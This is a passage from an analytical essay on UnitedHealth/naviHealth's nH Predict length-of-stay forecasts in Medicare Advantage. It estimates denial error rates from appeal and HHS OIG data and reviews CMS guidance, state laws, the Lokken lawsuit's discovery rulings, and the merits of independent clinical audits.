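Even if both of the families' figures were right, they would say almost nothing about denials in general. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have examined the other 9,980. If those were all correct, the error rate for all denials would be 0.18 percent, and if they were all wrong, it would be 99.98 percent. The general formula is

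error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of appeals they win, and u is the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong. The formula assumes that every appeal reached the right result. Appeal records can be used to calculate a and r but not u, which matters most when few people appeal. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a relative who can spend days on the phone, so r is a poor guide to u.

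Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests made in June 2024. The 19 insurers reviewed had 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of everyone in Medicare Advantage (PALTmed, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials*, 2026). The insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

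The next table applies the formula to both sets of figures.

| If this share of unchallenged denials was wrong | Error rate with the families' figures | Error rate with the inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

The HHS inspector general's figures provide a useful minimum, because insurers reversed about one in six of all their denials even though most patients never appealed. The inspector general concludes only that some patients were at first denied care they needed, and that the unchallenged denials are a concern.

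naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials when patients appealed. In LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, the trade group treats this as a measure of how often the contractors' algorithms or AI tools are wrong. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because it leaves out the denials nobody appealed. It also concerns whether patients could enter a facility, whereas nH Predict's disputed forecasts concern how long they could stay. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month in the review. If so, the 97 percent measures naviHealth's admission decisions without it.

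Reversal rates also vary widely with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports a reversal rate of 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. Appeal decisions can be wrong too. Millam lost her first two appeals before a judge ruled that her insurer should pay in full. By then she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

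An audit could estimate the unknown share of denials that are wrong. An auditor would draw, say, 400 denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and independent clinicians would judge each one without seeing the forecast. If they found 120 wrong, the estimate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 35 percent.

That would still give an error rate only for denials. To find how often the forecasts were wrong, the auditor would also have to sample patients who kept their coverage and compare each forecast with the date the patient became fit to leave. Any audit of files would miss some errors, because a clinician reading a record months later cannot find pneumonia that nobody wrote down. Independent doctors should therefore examine part of the sample in person before coverage ends.

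### Rules that require individual evidence

American courts required individual assessments long before nH Predict existed. Ross and Herman recount that in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing-home patients who seek daily physical therapy have a right to an individual assessment. Medicare decision-makers may not refuse claims by applying blanket rules that no law authorises.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 that applied a similar principle to Medicare Advantage from January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the specific patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. They may not rely on software that leaves those circumstances out.

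CMS told Ross and Herman in 2023, and repeated in guidance to insurers in February 2024, that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on that prediction alone. Coverage can end only when the patient no longer meets the requirements for that level of care, and the insurer must establish this by reassessing the patient before it sends the notice. A forecast from the day the invented woman arrived therefore cannot justify ending her coverage on day 17. But the guidance does not list what a reassessment must include, so a clinician who checked only her walking could still miss the pneumonia.

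California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires an insurer's software to use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. The software may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset", and only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could argue that a comparison on age and diagnosis is not based "solely" on group data, because any search for similar patients uses some facts about the current one. A forecast that ignored the treating doctor's instructions would be harder to defend.

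Other states followed. Maryland adopted a similar ban on relying solely on group data. Arizona requires a medical director to use independent judgment in reviewing each denial based on medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such a denial, even in part. These laws give little protection to patients like Walter and Millam, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

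WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare that began in 2026, uses AI tools to screen requests for certain services. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. Like Arizona's law, this requirement specifies who must decide. It does not ensure that the clinician has enough evidence. The 2024 guidance comes closer to doing so by requiring a new assessment of the patient.

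### What the Lokken case can settle

Gene Lokken, 91, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, his doctor did not let him put weight on the leg until late June. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His physical therapist had noted weakness and reduced movement. The family alleges that the company did not review these notes, and says it also rejected his appeal.

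In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families may try to prove that the company used AI instead. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents' terms.

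Whether the evidence was sufficient is a separate question. The company might win if physicians made every decision, even if those physicians lacked an essential fact. The families might win despite accurate forecasts if the program made the decisions.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the documents that the families wanted. These include records of how nH Predict works, what its developers intended it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians. The company must also produce records from its AI Review Board, its projected savings on post-hospital care, and the evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long patients stay. Elkins cited a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The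 increase makes these records relevant, but it does not show whether the forecasts caused the additional denials or how many of those denials were wrong.

Elkins did not require the company to produce the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The case may therefore show how managers used the forecast but not how accurate it was. The disciplinary records could be more informative than the code, because they may show what happened to staff who departed from the forecast.

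The court has not yet certified a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the court extended UnitedHealth's production deadline to 29 April. In August the families opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. They argued in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it came only weeks before their expert evidence was due. Elkins allowed the addition on 1 September. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts.

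### Checks that a target can defeat

A simple program could have caught some of the wrong forecasts by comparing the predicted discharge date with the last day of a prescription for intravenous medicine, or with the date when a patient may first put weight on a broken leg. It would have flagged the forecasts for both Millam and the patient that LeadingAge described. New pneumonia would require another examination, with the result and its date entered in a required field.

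A warning helps only if somebody has to act on it. In 2021, naviHealth employees noted that two patients still needed intravenous antibiotics after their forecast dates, but physician reviewers ended payment anyway. A supervisor told staff that one reviewer, who had repeatedly overturned their recommendations, "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document. If the system had blocked each denial notice until a reviewer explained how the patient would receive the antibiotics, the reviewer could not have overlooked the note.

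Better displays of similar patients would probably have changed little. Those displays are meant to stop people from believing a wrong recommendation, but the case manager Ross and Herman describe already doubted the 17-day prediction. People whose jobs depend on meeting a number may follow it even if they don't believe it. For the same reason, a range would not have helped much. If the program had reported 5 to 29 days instead of 17, managers could still have measured staff against the middle of the range.

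Abstention would have worked only if patients without a forecast did not count towards the target. If managers had used an average stay for those patients instead, the case manager would have faced the same pressure as before.

Routine accuracy checks would have been misleading. If case managers keep total stays within 1 percent of the forecast, the forecasts will look almost perfect in total, no matter how many patients leave too early. Appeals avoid this problem because a judge can look at the patient's condition instead of the discharge date, but Walter waited more than a year for her ruling.

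The most reliable check would be to have independent doctors with no target to meet examine patients without seeing the forecast. An insurer could choose a random sample of patients shortly before their coverage is due to end and keep paying for their care until the results are in. The examinations would protect the sampled patients from a wrong forecast and show how often forecasts were wrong for the others.
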